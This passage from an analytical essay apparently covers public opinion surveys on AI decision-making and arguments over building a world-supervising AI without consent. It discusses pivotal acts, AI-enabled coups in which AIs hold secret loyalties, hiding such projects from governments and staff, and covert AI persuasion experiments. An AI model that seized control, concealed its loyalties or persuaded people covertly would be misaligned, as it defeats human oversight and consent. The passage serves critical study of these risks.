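Much of the experimental work builds on a German study by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, which *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) includes in a review of public attitudes. In April 2019, Starke and Lünich showed 572 members of a volunteer online panel a short text about the European Union's annual budget, with the same pie chart of spending for everyone. One group read that EU politicians alone had decided the budget, another that an AI had proposed it and politicians had passed it, and the third that an AI alone had decided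 it.

Participants then rated the process and the result on five-point scales. The table compares the two arrangements with AI to politicians deciding alone.

| What participants rated | AI proposes, politicians approve | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' opportunity to take part | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Whether the process was fair and appropriate | No clear difference | −0.35 |
| Whether it would achieve the budget's goals | No clear difference | −0.22 |
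| Acceptance of the decision | No clear difference | −0.35 |

Participants were less willing to accept an identical budget when an AI alone had chosen it. The differences were moderate, but the politicians' scores were already low. Politicians received only 1.90 out of 5 for giving citizens an opportunity to take part, and the AI scored lower. The volunteers were not representative of Germany's population, which affects the average scores more than the comparison between groups.

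Lünich and Starke later studied a more practical case with Jule Roth. In July and August 2022, they asked 1,205 Germans to judge a process for choosing wind turbine sites. The sites were proposed either by an AI, using technical data and information about local opinion, or by a council of citizens. A public authority made the final decision in both versions. Participants rated the AI version 0.23 points lower for citizens' opportunity to take part, but the study detected no difference in perceived fairness, expected results or acceptance.

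Even the 0.23 may exaggerate people's dislike of AI. The human version included a citizens' council, which most planning decisions do not have, so participants may have been reacting to the loss of the council.

The same experiment bears on whether an emergency would make people more willing to accept AI. Half of the participants read a statement in which Germany's economics minister, Robert Habeck, described energy as a weapon. Reading it had no detectable effect on how they judged the AI. This is only weak evidence that a crisis would not increase acceptance, because Russia had invaded Ukraine five months earlier and many participants in both groups already saw energy as a matter of national security. Reading a minister's warning is also very different from living through a disaster.

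These results are encouraging for a supervisory AI that proposes actions for humans to approve, but it is difficult to decide which humans should approve them. If each nuclear power could veto action against itself, the AI could not restrain the countries that most need restraining. Without these vetoes, those countries' citizens would not have the safeguard that made the German participants comfortable.

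### AI that decides alone

Pickering and colleagues also asked about "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians". Average support was 1.40 in the UK, 0.72 points lower than for AI advice, and 2.21 in Japan, only 0.27 points lower. Nearly four in five British respondents did not support the idea at all. Pickering and colleagues link the difference between the countries to Japan's longer acceptance of robots and automation. Some of it may also reflect how people answer surveys, since Japanese respondents often favour the middle of the scale.

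Two surveys by IE University in Spain seem to show much greater enthusiasm. *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019) reports that 25% of people surveyed in eight countries were "somewhat or totally in favor" of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. The headline suggests that these people would choose AI over politicians, but someone who is somewhat in favour may still want politicians to make most of those decisions.

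The second survey covered 2,769 people in 11 countries. According to Pérez-Ortiz in *Will AI replace policymakers?*, the question was about reducing the number of MPs and giving those seats to an algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". She reports that 51% of Europeans were in favour, and IE University's *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots* also reported support from more than half.

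That question combines several proposals. Someone who thinks their country has too many politicians might say yes for that reason alone. The wording also includes the premise that the algorithm would serve the respondent's interests, which is the main thing an opponent would doubt. An AI with some of the seats in a parliament can still be outvoted, whereas a supervisory AI could overrule the parliament.

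The overall figure averages over large differences between countries. *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (Protothema, 2021) reports that 69% of respondents in the UK opposed the idea, as did 56% in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany. Support in some other European countries must have been well above half. The British result is consistent with the later findings of Pickering and colleagues, so British opposition probably doesn't depend on just one survey question.

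Opinion also varies with occupation. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a 2020 study covering 142 countries, in which 47% of business and government executives were enthusiastic about AI decision-making, compared with 35% of manufacturing and service workers. The gap may exist because executives expect AI to work for them and workers expect it to make decisions about them.

Acceptance of AI appears to have fallen as the technology has become more familiar. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares survey answers from before and after the spread of systems such as ChatGPT. In the main question, respondents said how acceptable they would find it for an AI system to make a particular decision. Respondents to the later survey found such decisions less acceptable.

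Voters have had few chances to choose an AI in a real election. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* notes that an "AI Mayor" candidacy received only 516 votes in 2022. Most unusual candidates do badly, so this result is weak evidence of how voters feel about AI, but it doesn't suggest that they want an AI in office.

### AI that nobody can overrule

A few survey questions come closer to the authority a supervisory AI would have. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that 28% of Global Dialogues participants agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome. This is a large minority for such a drastic idea. But the question did not mention force or permanence, and some participants may have pictured an AI ignoring a foolish office rule.

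Respondents to the survey of 69 countries were more resistant when the questions mentioned what was at stake. Even when asked to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed that humans should decide because humans have to live with the result.

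In the same survey, 36.6% thought AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives, but only 3.7% chose an AI to decide for them. So at most about one in ten of those who thought AI could decide better wanted it to decide. Many people seem to share Estlund's view that being good at making decisions does not give anyone the right to make them for others.

The 36.6% figure is uncertain. Agnew, the organisation's research director, reports 37% for government representatives, but *Democracy and AI* gives 58% for *local* elected representatives. A 21-point difference in the answers to such similar questions suggests that many people have no settled opinion.

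A large majority of Americans want to be able to turn powerful AI off. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters surveyed on 10 and 11 June 2026 supported a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, while 6% opposed it. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which covers a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reports that 8 in 10 Americans want AI kept under human control.

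The 86% figure may overstate how much people care, since it is easy to agree that a dangerous machine should have an off switch. Still, Yudkowsky and Goertzel both decided against a human override, so their systems would lack something most American voters say they want.

The question also did not specify who would control the switch. An American who wants one probably imagines the United States controlling it, which would not reassure people in China. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from AI, found that Americans most often chose international bodies to decide whether to develop advanced AI. But support for international authority may depend on who belongs to it. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55% favoured coordinating safety standards with allies and 26% opposed it, while about three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans wanted to keep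 AI from America's adversaries. Supporting an international regulator also does not imply supporting a world government, especially one run by an AI.

### Whether anyone should build superintelligence

A supervisory AI as powerful as the Sysop would have to be superintelligent, and most Americans are wary of building superintelligent AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) reports an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, in which 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. About 30% thought nobody should ever develop it, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

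Later polls had similar results. In February 2026, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In the Associated Press poll that October, 64% said "too fast". In September, 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems.

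Most of these people do not reject AI altogether. A September 2026 poll, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow its development but not stop it. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever the benefits.

Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between pairs of policies. These included a ban on companies building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, and mandatory standards requiring safeguards against extreme risks, including AI that evades human control.

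| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| A ban or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

Changing the alternative reduced support for the ban by 42 percentage points, ten times the survey's stated margin of error of 4.2 points. Both rows describe the same 1,007 people, but someone who saw only one could report either that Americans want to ban stronger AI (the first row) or that they do not (the second). The most natural explanation is that these voters want protection and prefer the least drastic policy that seems to offer it.

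### Campaigns, protests and a bill

Organised opposition has brought together people who agree on little else. In October 2025, Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and former national security officials signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until the work had "strong public buy-in" and there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* announced the statement together with the poll described above. On these terms, even a supervisory AI that scientists considered safe would need the public's agreement.

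The opposition reached Congress the following year. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders' office announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill, which has not become law, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that the announcement referred to the break-in at Hugging Face, and that it was unclear how much support the bill would receive.

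*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers a system that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the American government. Because the second definition depends on what the AI could do, whatever its intentions, a perfectly benevolent Sysop would meet it. Sparrow thinks a friendly superintelligence would still be a master for much the same reason.

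People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. The new agency would monitor advanced AI throughout its life and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent anyone else from building one. The sponsors share some goals with advocates of a supervisory AI, including close monitoring and a worldwide ban on dangerous systems, but they want human officials to do the work.

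The idea is popular, at least in outline. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters polled by the firm Data for Progress supported the proposal, including 63% of Republicans, while 25% opposed it. The pollsters asked only whether respondents supported or opposed the bill. Support might have been much lower, as it was in the AI Policy Institute's survey, if they had offered mandatory standards as an alternative.

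Opposition also appears in local politics. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that legislators in about a dozen states were considering bans on building data centres, although few of the strictest proposals seemed likely to pass. In Michigan, William Lawrence won a Democratic nomination for Congress partly by appealing to voters' fears about data centres. Street protests specifically about AI safety can be much smaller, such as the small group the Associated Press photographed holding signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on the subject.

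Some opposition comes from inside the industry, whose employees could do more than most protesters to stop a project. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Several researchers at leading companies publicly supported his warning. But they were objecting to systems that might escape control, and some might welcome a supervisory AI if they thought someone could build it safely.

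### More than a billion users

OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Such widespread use of AI does not refute the objections people raise in surveys, because users have accepted a service that they can usually stop using or replace with a competitor's. A man can ignore a chatbot's bad tax advice, but he could not ignore a supervisory AI's decisions, and neither could a neighbour who has never used a chatbot.

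John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that someone who merely travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to obey its laws. Even if he was right, the traveller knows that the road belongs to a country with laws, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has no reason to think she is accepting a government. Many people also use AI because their employer requires it, which is weaker evidence of approval than a free choice.

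Users may not trust the companies behind the service, either. Agnew reports that 36.9% of participants in the Global Dialogues distrusted AI companies, compared with 15.5% who distrusted chatbots. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% of people in the United States trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Someone might ask Claude or ChatGPT for medical advice and still strongly oppose Anthropic or OpenAI building an AI to supervise the world.

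Using AI may still make people more willing to accept its decisions. In the survey by Pickering and colleagues, people who felt they knew how AI could help them were more willing to let it make political decisions. Other things being equal, the most confident scored about 1 point higher than the least confident on the five-point scale in Japan, and 0.3 higher in the UK. But people who already like AI may learn more about it, and acceptance of AI decisions fell during the years when use grew fastest.

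People's dependence on AI could matter more than their approval of it. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 26.6% of participants would already let an AI represent their arguments at a community meeting, and 9.5% would let it attend in their place. If enough people did this, AIs could end up doing most of the debating without anyone having voted for it, and people's acceptance of the arrangement would not make it legitimate.

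### Deep opposition or distrust of politicians

This evidence could mean that most people firmly object to being ruled by a machine, or that they dislike their politicians so much that many would welcome a competent AI ruler.

The second reading has some support. TechCentral reported that Diego Rubio, who directed the centre behind IE University's surveys, thought the 2019 result probably reflected growing mistrust of governments and politicians. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* found that participants trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives. AI may also make politicians look worse by comparison, since people judge human decision-makers more harshly after thinking about decisions by AI, according to the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*.

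Pickering and colleagues found no sign that people who trust their government less are keener to replace politicians with AI. In Japan, people at the top of the trust scale were slightly more willing to let AI decide than those at the bottom, by about 0.3 points. In the UK, trust made no significant difference. British respondents trusted their government less than Japanese respondents did, yet were much more hostile to AI decisions. In the German wind-power experiment, people who trusted politicians rated the process higher, whether or not it used AI.

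A likely explanation is that people expect politicians or companies to control the AI. A voter who thinks his government is corrupt has little reason to want that government to install an all-powerful AI. The Associated Press poll found that Americans had little confidence in either major party to manage AI, so both Democrats and Republicans would probably distrust a supervisor built by the other party. An AI that no human controlled would avoid this suspicion, but people would also be unable to shut it down.

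Opposition to an AI that rules alone therefore seems broad, especially in the UK and the United States, two nuclear powers whose governments have to win elections. It is much less certain that the opposition is deep. Majorities in some European countries apparently liked the idea of an algorithm in parliament, and 28% of participants in the Global Dialogues would let AI override the authorities. Few people have thought about the subject for long, and conversations with AI can change people's minds.

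The biggest unknown is what people would choose if they believed the alternative to a supervisory AI was a catastrophe. Voters polled by the AI Policy Institute supported a ban by a wide margin when the only alternative was no regulation, and people might also support a supervisory AI if the alternative were frightening enough. But the voters abandoned the ban when offered safeguards without one. Advocates of a supervisory AI would probably lose the same voters to any plan that promised similar protection under human control, unless they could show that such plans had failed.

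## Building it without consent

Even if most people would refuse a supervisory AI, its builders could go ahead without asking them. Most people who have defended acting alone believe that the alternative is extinction and that there is no time to persuade everyone.

### The dispute over democracy

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky thought that public disapproval of AI would most likely come from panic, and that politicians would respond with unworkable policies. He wrote that misinformation had "a good chance of peaking at the worst possible time".

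He doubted that any law could make an AI friendly. Legislators would prefer rules that sounded absolute, such as commands an AI could never override, and he thought these would fail. Even a law based on the right theory would be impossible to enforce. He compared it to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which is divided into well-separated parts. Programmers who did not understand the idea would write code that only looked modular. He preferred to trust that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers. He thought a ban would be worse than regulation, because it would push research out of public view and hand the lead to whoever ignored it.

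Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, replied two years later in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), calling the neglect of politics a "fundamental error". He expected the most powerful AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by wealthy organisations, not on researchers' desktop machines. The owners would choose the AIs' values, so companies would build AIs to pursue profit and governments would build them to pursue power, whatever the researchers wanted. He thought only a strong public movement, acting through elected governments, could force these organisations to protect everyone's interests. He accused Yudkowsky's institute of "contempt for the democratic process" and said the debate reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

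The charge of contempt is only partly fair. Yudkowsky published his design and wanted other researchers to criticise it. He also wrote that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" fails as a social process as soon as someone else makes the same demand. He meant this as an objection to regulators, but it applies at least as well to anyone who wants to install a Sysop.

Hibbard was right about who would own the computers. But he expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and very rapid improvement in AI, which would give governments time to act. Goertzel, who took part in the debate, thought the main disagreement was about this speed. In a later message, *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard accepted that regulation would come too late if AI improved before the public could react.

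Yudkowsky eventually asked governments for much more than Hibbard had. In 2001, he thought stopping AI development was practically impossible. But his 2023 *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called for shutting it down because making superhuman AI safe could take at least thirty years.

### The pivotal act

A year before that appeal, Yudkowsky had set out the reasons why one group might have to act alone. His essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) uses "pivotal act" for a single large task, carried out with a powerful AI, that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with broad abilities like a human's. The reasoning is as follows:

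1. Suitable chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving, so two years after the leading group is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to.
2. If the leading groups all hold back, they only delay this, unless progress in hardware and software stops across the whole Earth.
3. Building a weak, safe AI does not help, because it leaves everyone else free to build a dangerous one.
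4. The first group with a powerful AI that it can control must therefore use it to stop the others, while there are still few of them.

His usual example is an AI that sends out nanomachines to "burn all GPUs", the chips used to train AI. He did not recommend this. He thought the public would find every real candidate unacceptable, so he chose an example he could disown that still showed how much power the task required.

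In the essay, he also says he would accept an AI that could perform such a task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This makes sense to someone who thinks that everyone will almost certainly die otherwise. Suppose an act has a 30% chance of causing extinction and otherwise removes the danger completely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction without the act at 95% would conclude that it greatly reduces the risk, while someone who puts that chance at 10% would conclude that it triples the risk. Both are reasoning correctly from their own estimates, but the builders would impose theirs on eight billion people.

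If several groups can act, the most alarmed or most confident one makes the decision. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that their AI is safe enough to use, the chance that at least one of them uses its AI is 65%.

The definition of "pivotal act" hides some of this risk. According to a note in *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth*, an online discussion, an editor checked with Yudkowsky and then redefined the term as a *good* action that transforms the situation. A seizure of power that ends in tyranny does not count as a pivotal act under that definition, but the builders have to decide whether to go ahead before they know how it will end.

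A pivotal act could in principle happen once and be over, whereas a supervisory AI keeps its power. In practice, people could rebuild the chip factories. Unless a delay of a few years was enough, the AI would have to keep watching for new ones, which would make it a supervisor.

### Critch's objections

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that merely intending a pivotal act does harm. His essay *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) describes a company that plans to shut down all its rivals by force. It has to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an opponent. They cooperate badly with outsiders and, as the company grows, begin to distrust one another. Once they have a powerful AI, they feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them. Employees who leave take knowledge of the plan to other companies. Those companies then race harder and start to fear for their safety.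 Critch added in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that the company's chief executive would also have reason to worry, since an employee with such views might steal a copy of the AI on a thumb drive.

Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that someone will eventually build an unsafe one if the world allows it. But he denies that the first company to build AGI has to be the one to prevent this. Before it reaches AGI, the company will probably develop AI with other surprising abilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who doubted the danger. They can then help regulate the technology. He wants humanity to have a way to disable runaway AI in an emergency, such as devices that destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he doesn't want AI companies to prepare them. Different states and companies could each build and install part of such a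 system, in what he calls a pivotal process.

Yudkowsky asked Critch to describe the "world global dictatorship" that would operate the devices, and the violence it would use against countries that refused to have their computers monitored. He said he had talked about burning chips because he wanted to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that Critch's plan sounded gentler only because it was vague.

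Other readers questioned whether outsiders would help. One wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan for someone who cannot persuade the United Nations to care. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* distinguished a project unlikely to *cause* a disaster from one unlikely to be *followed* by a disaster. When American regulators held back COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented some harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Extra procedures might likewise slow the most careful AI project until a careless one overtook it. *Pivotal acts means something specific*, another defence of the idea, objects to general maxims, such as the claim that heroism never makes much difference, because they don't indicate when a situation is an exception.

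Yudkowsky is right that a worldwide shutdown system would need intrusive monitoring however it was created, but its origin would still matter for consent. A country that installed its own devices could inspect them and perhaps remove them, which a country whose chips had just melted could not do. The hard case for Critch is a powerful country that refuses to take part.

The American and European interventions of 2026 partly support his belief that outsiders respond to evidence, though they fell far short of a worldwide process. His predictions about mistrust are harder to check because no leading company has announced plans for a pivotal act, but they fit the logic of preventive attack.

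### Who would have to be kept in the dark

Secrecy and speed both lower a project's exposure to its opponents without winning anyone's agreement.

Secrecy becomes much harder as more people learn the plan. If everyone who knows has the same small, independent chance of revealing it each year, the chance that it stays secret for two years is:

| People who know | Each has a 0.1% yearly chance of revealing it | Each has a 1% yearly chance |
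|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96% | 67% |
| 200 | 67% | 2% |
| 2,000 | 2% | Practically zero |

A company might keep the number of people who know the secret small by hiding only its purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic are openly building powerful AI, so their leaders would only have to hide a plan to use it against all other projects. But Yudkowsky and others have publicly argued for pivotal acts, so a rival government could suspect such a plan even without a leak.

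The leading American companies would also have struggled to hide such a plan from their own government in 2026. By that autumn, the Commerce Department had shown its power over Anthropic's models, European officials were questioning both companies, and an Anthropic employee had resigned with a public warning. A company preparing to disable the world's data centres would have had to deceive all these people and many of its own staff. Even if the deception worked, its government might have seized the AI as soon as the company acted and used it for other purposes.

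A secret project by a government, or by a company working with one, is more plausible. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know what they were making. Harry Truman received a full account only after he became president in April 1945. By then, Soviet spies had been sending Moscow information about the bomb for years. The secrecy hid the project better from American voters than from the Soviet Union, the rival it was supposed to exclude. If the same happened with a supervisory AI, the public could not object to it, while the states best able to attack it would know about it.

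Hibbard expected whistleblowers to soon expose any hidden project in an open society, and found it "hard to imagine a safe singularity created in secret". (The singularity is the point at which AI begins to improve extremely fast.) Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that the builders must succeed on the "first critical try", because a serious failure would kill everyone. A team that hides from outside experts and hurries to beat its opponents is less likely to find a fatal mistake.

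Moving fast could make consent unnecessary only if the AI gained physical power before anyone could respond. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* describes an AI that emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins, which form a tiny factory that builds better machines. The AI in this scenario is hostile, but a benevolent one could take the same route. If this is possible, public opposition would hardly matter. If the AI instead needs new ordinary factories, its builders will have to order equipment, assemble it and fix what goes wrong, which could take years and would attract attention.

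Human sabotage has been slow and incomplete. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, took years to prepare and had one well-understood target, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It destroyed perhaps a tenth of the plant's centrifuges. A pivotal act would have to disable nearly every dangerous AI project in the world, including those in unknown locations. A superintelligence might do far better, but its builders would be relying on abilities they could not safely test beforehand.

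### How it would look from outside

If a company with entirely good intentions carried out a pivotal act, everyone else would see a small group using an AI that only it controlled to overpower the world's governments, which is also what they would see if the group wanted to rule.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, examines how a few people could use AI to seize a country. It identifies three conditions that make this easier. Each would also help a benevolent group that acted without consent.

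| Condition | Use in a selfish coup | Use in a benevolent seizure |
|---|---|---|
| An AI workforce is loyal to an institution's leaders | Nobody refuses an illegal order | No employee obstructs or leaks the plan |
| AIs have secret loyalties | They serve the plotters while appearing to serve their users | They prepare the act while appearing to be ordinary products |
| A few people alone have the strongest AI | Nobody else can resist | Nobody else can interfere |

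The report's summary, *AI-enabled coups*, points out that even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants. If AI can replace these people, a well-meaning group no longer has to convince anyone that its intentions are good. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. These are also the people best placed to attempt a pivotal act. A post announcing the report, also called *AI-enabled coups*, suggests that someone could take over the world in a similar way.

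Outsiders cannot judge the group's intentions by what it says, since a selfish group would also claim to be saving the world. Suppose a citizen thinks a selfish seizure of power would be five times as bad as a benevolent one would be good. She should welcome a seizure only if she is at least 83% sure it is benevolent. Few people would be that sure about a company in another country, so most would have good reason to resist even a group that deserved their trust.

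Safeguards against coups would also stop benevolent groups from taking power. An inspector who searched an AI for secret loyalties would report a hidden plan whether its aim was to save the world or to rule it. Defenders of pivotal acts therefore have to either oppose such inspections or accept them for their own side. The builders might also be wrong about whether they would give up power, because a group that took it in an emergency could sincerely keep finding reasons to think the emergency was not over.

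### AI against the best human persuaders

A group that could not hide from its opponents might use its AI to change their minds. Two sets of experiments in 2026 tested how well AI can do this, with very different results.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. They did not know which they were talking to, and half the conversations lasted less than 14 minutes. The table shows how many points each group of humans moved participants, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved them.

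| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's additional effect |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

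The AI could also influence what people did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect was no longer detectable, nor was the AI's advantage in raising donations.

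### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A supervisory AI might prefer to influence public opinion secretly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this kind of persuasion on 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a specially built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that subtly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

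The hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, the campaign's effect would be about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from chance, and the conversation's would be about 21 points.

The chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more, 40% of the people in the hidden campaign never had a conversation that mentioned it. Those who encountered the arguments changed their views only slightly. Participants in the campaign also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues add that outside auditors could detect such a campaign by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions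 and checking whether its answers change.

Neither team asked about a supervisory AI, but their figures give a rough idea of what persuasion might achieve. Suppose that 30% of a country's voters support installing one. If every voter had an open conversation as effective as the one about basic income, support would rise to 51%, enough to win a referendum. If only half of them agreed to talk, it would reach about 40%. If the effect faded as much as Hackenburg and colleagues found, with about 14% of it remaining, the full 21-point gain would shrink to about 3 points within a year. The builders might therefore win one vote, but they would lose support unless they kept persuading people.

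These estimates may be too high, because few Americans have firm views on basic income, while many would feel strongly about being ruled by a machine. Opponents could also use their own persuasive AIs, unless the supervisor had banned them. On the other hand, nobody has tested a superhuman persuader, and one that controlled people's news and entertainment could have far more chances to persuade them than a chatbot that waits for questions. Leaders could still refuse to talk to it, and a president deciding whether to bomb its data centre would have advisers, intelligence reports and good reason to be suspicious.

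### Whether persuaded people have consented

Persuasion does not by itself invalidate consent. A doctor who talks a reluctant patient into a vaccination has the patient's consent if the patient understands the choice and the doctor has not lied or threatened them. An honest AI that explained the risks of engineered viruses well might leave voters better informed than they are in most elections, and their consent would be actual rather than hypothetical.

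However, people who cannot tell true claims from false ones cannot easily know whether the AI is being honest. They would need someone else to check its claims. Otherwise, their only information about whether to give the AI power would come from the AI itself, which would be asking for that power.

Persuasion can be a problem even if every claim is true, because a skilled persuader can select true claims for either side. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot argued for or against basic income as instructed. In open conversations, it moved supporters against the policy by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents towards it by 0.22. A participant's change of mind therefore showed which side the chatbot had been told to argue, not whether basic income is a good idea. Similarly, if a superhuman AI could win 90% approval for either a good supervisor or a bad one, nobody could tell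 from the vote which kind they were getting. Human campaigners also argue for whatever side they are on, but in a free election their opponents usually have advocates of similar ability.

Voters could have more confidence in the result if an equally capable AI argued the other side, and if they voted again a year later, when much of the initial persuasive effect would probably have worn off. But builders who feared that a rival was about to finish a dangerous AI would not want to wait a year, and a second vote would be useless if the first had already installed a system that nobody could remove. Someone who understood these problems might reasonably refuse to discuss the matter with the AI, and its builders would then have to win her agreement through people she already trusted.

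## Designs meant to be acceptable

Several later proposals would make a supervisory AI less powerful than the Sysop, set an end date for it, or divide its power among many AIs, partly so that governments and people will agree to it. A government deciding whether to accept such a system would want to know what it may forbid, who can stop it, whether it ends, whether a country can leave, and who gains from it. The government would also want to know whether the system could still do its job after these concessions.

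To compare these designs, suppose better algorithms have made training runs of more than 10²⁵ computing operations dangerous, and nearly every country has agreed to forbid them. This is the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks. A state of 50 million people secretly starts such a run, using 8,000 H100 chips in an ordinary-looking building. The building draws about 8 megawatts, just under the level at which satellites reliably find data centres. At realistic speeds, the chips perform about 2.8 × 10²³ operations a day. The run passes the limit in its sixth week and finishes after 90 days, having used two and a half times the permitted number of operations.

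### The AI Nanny's limits

The AI Nanny would have a good chance of stopping this run. It would watch chip sales and electricity use everywhere, and it could cut the building's power or send robots. Goertzel compares it to a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps.

The state would object, but the Nanny's limits would do little to protect it. The Nanny would have a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose. The state has only 0.6% of the world's 8 billion people. Even the United States, China and India together have only about 40%, so if a strong majority means two-thirds, unanimous opposition in all three would not restrain the Nanny. The inhibition protects humanity as a whole, but it protects a single country only if enough people elsewhere also object, even if that country is among those best able to wreck the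 project.

The end date is also a smaller concession than it seems, because within 200 years the Nanny has to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI, not to governments or voters. Goertzel calls the number somewhat arbitrary. If researchers learned how to build a safe superintelligence after 20 years, people would have to wait another 180, and he advises patience because he expects life under the Nanny to be pleasant. If nobody had learned how by the end, one option would be to launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries.

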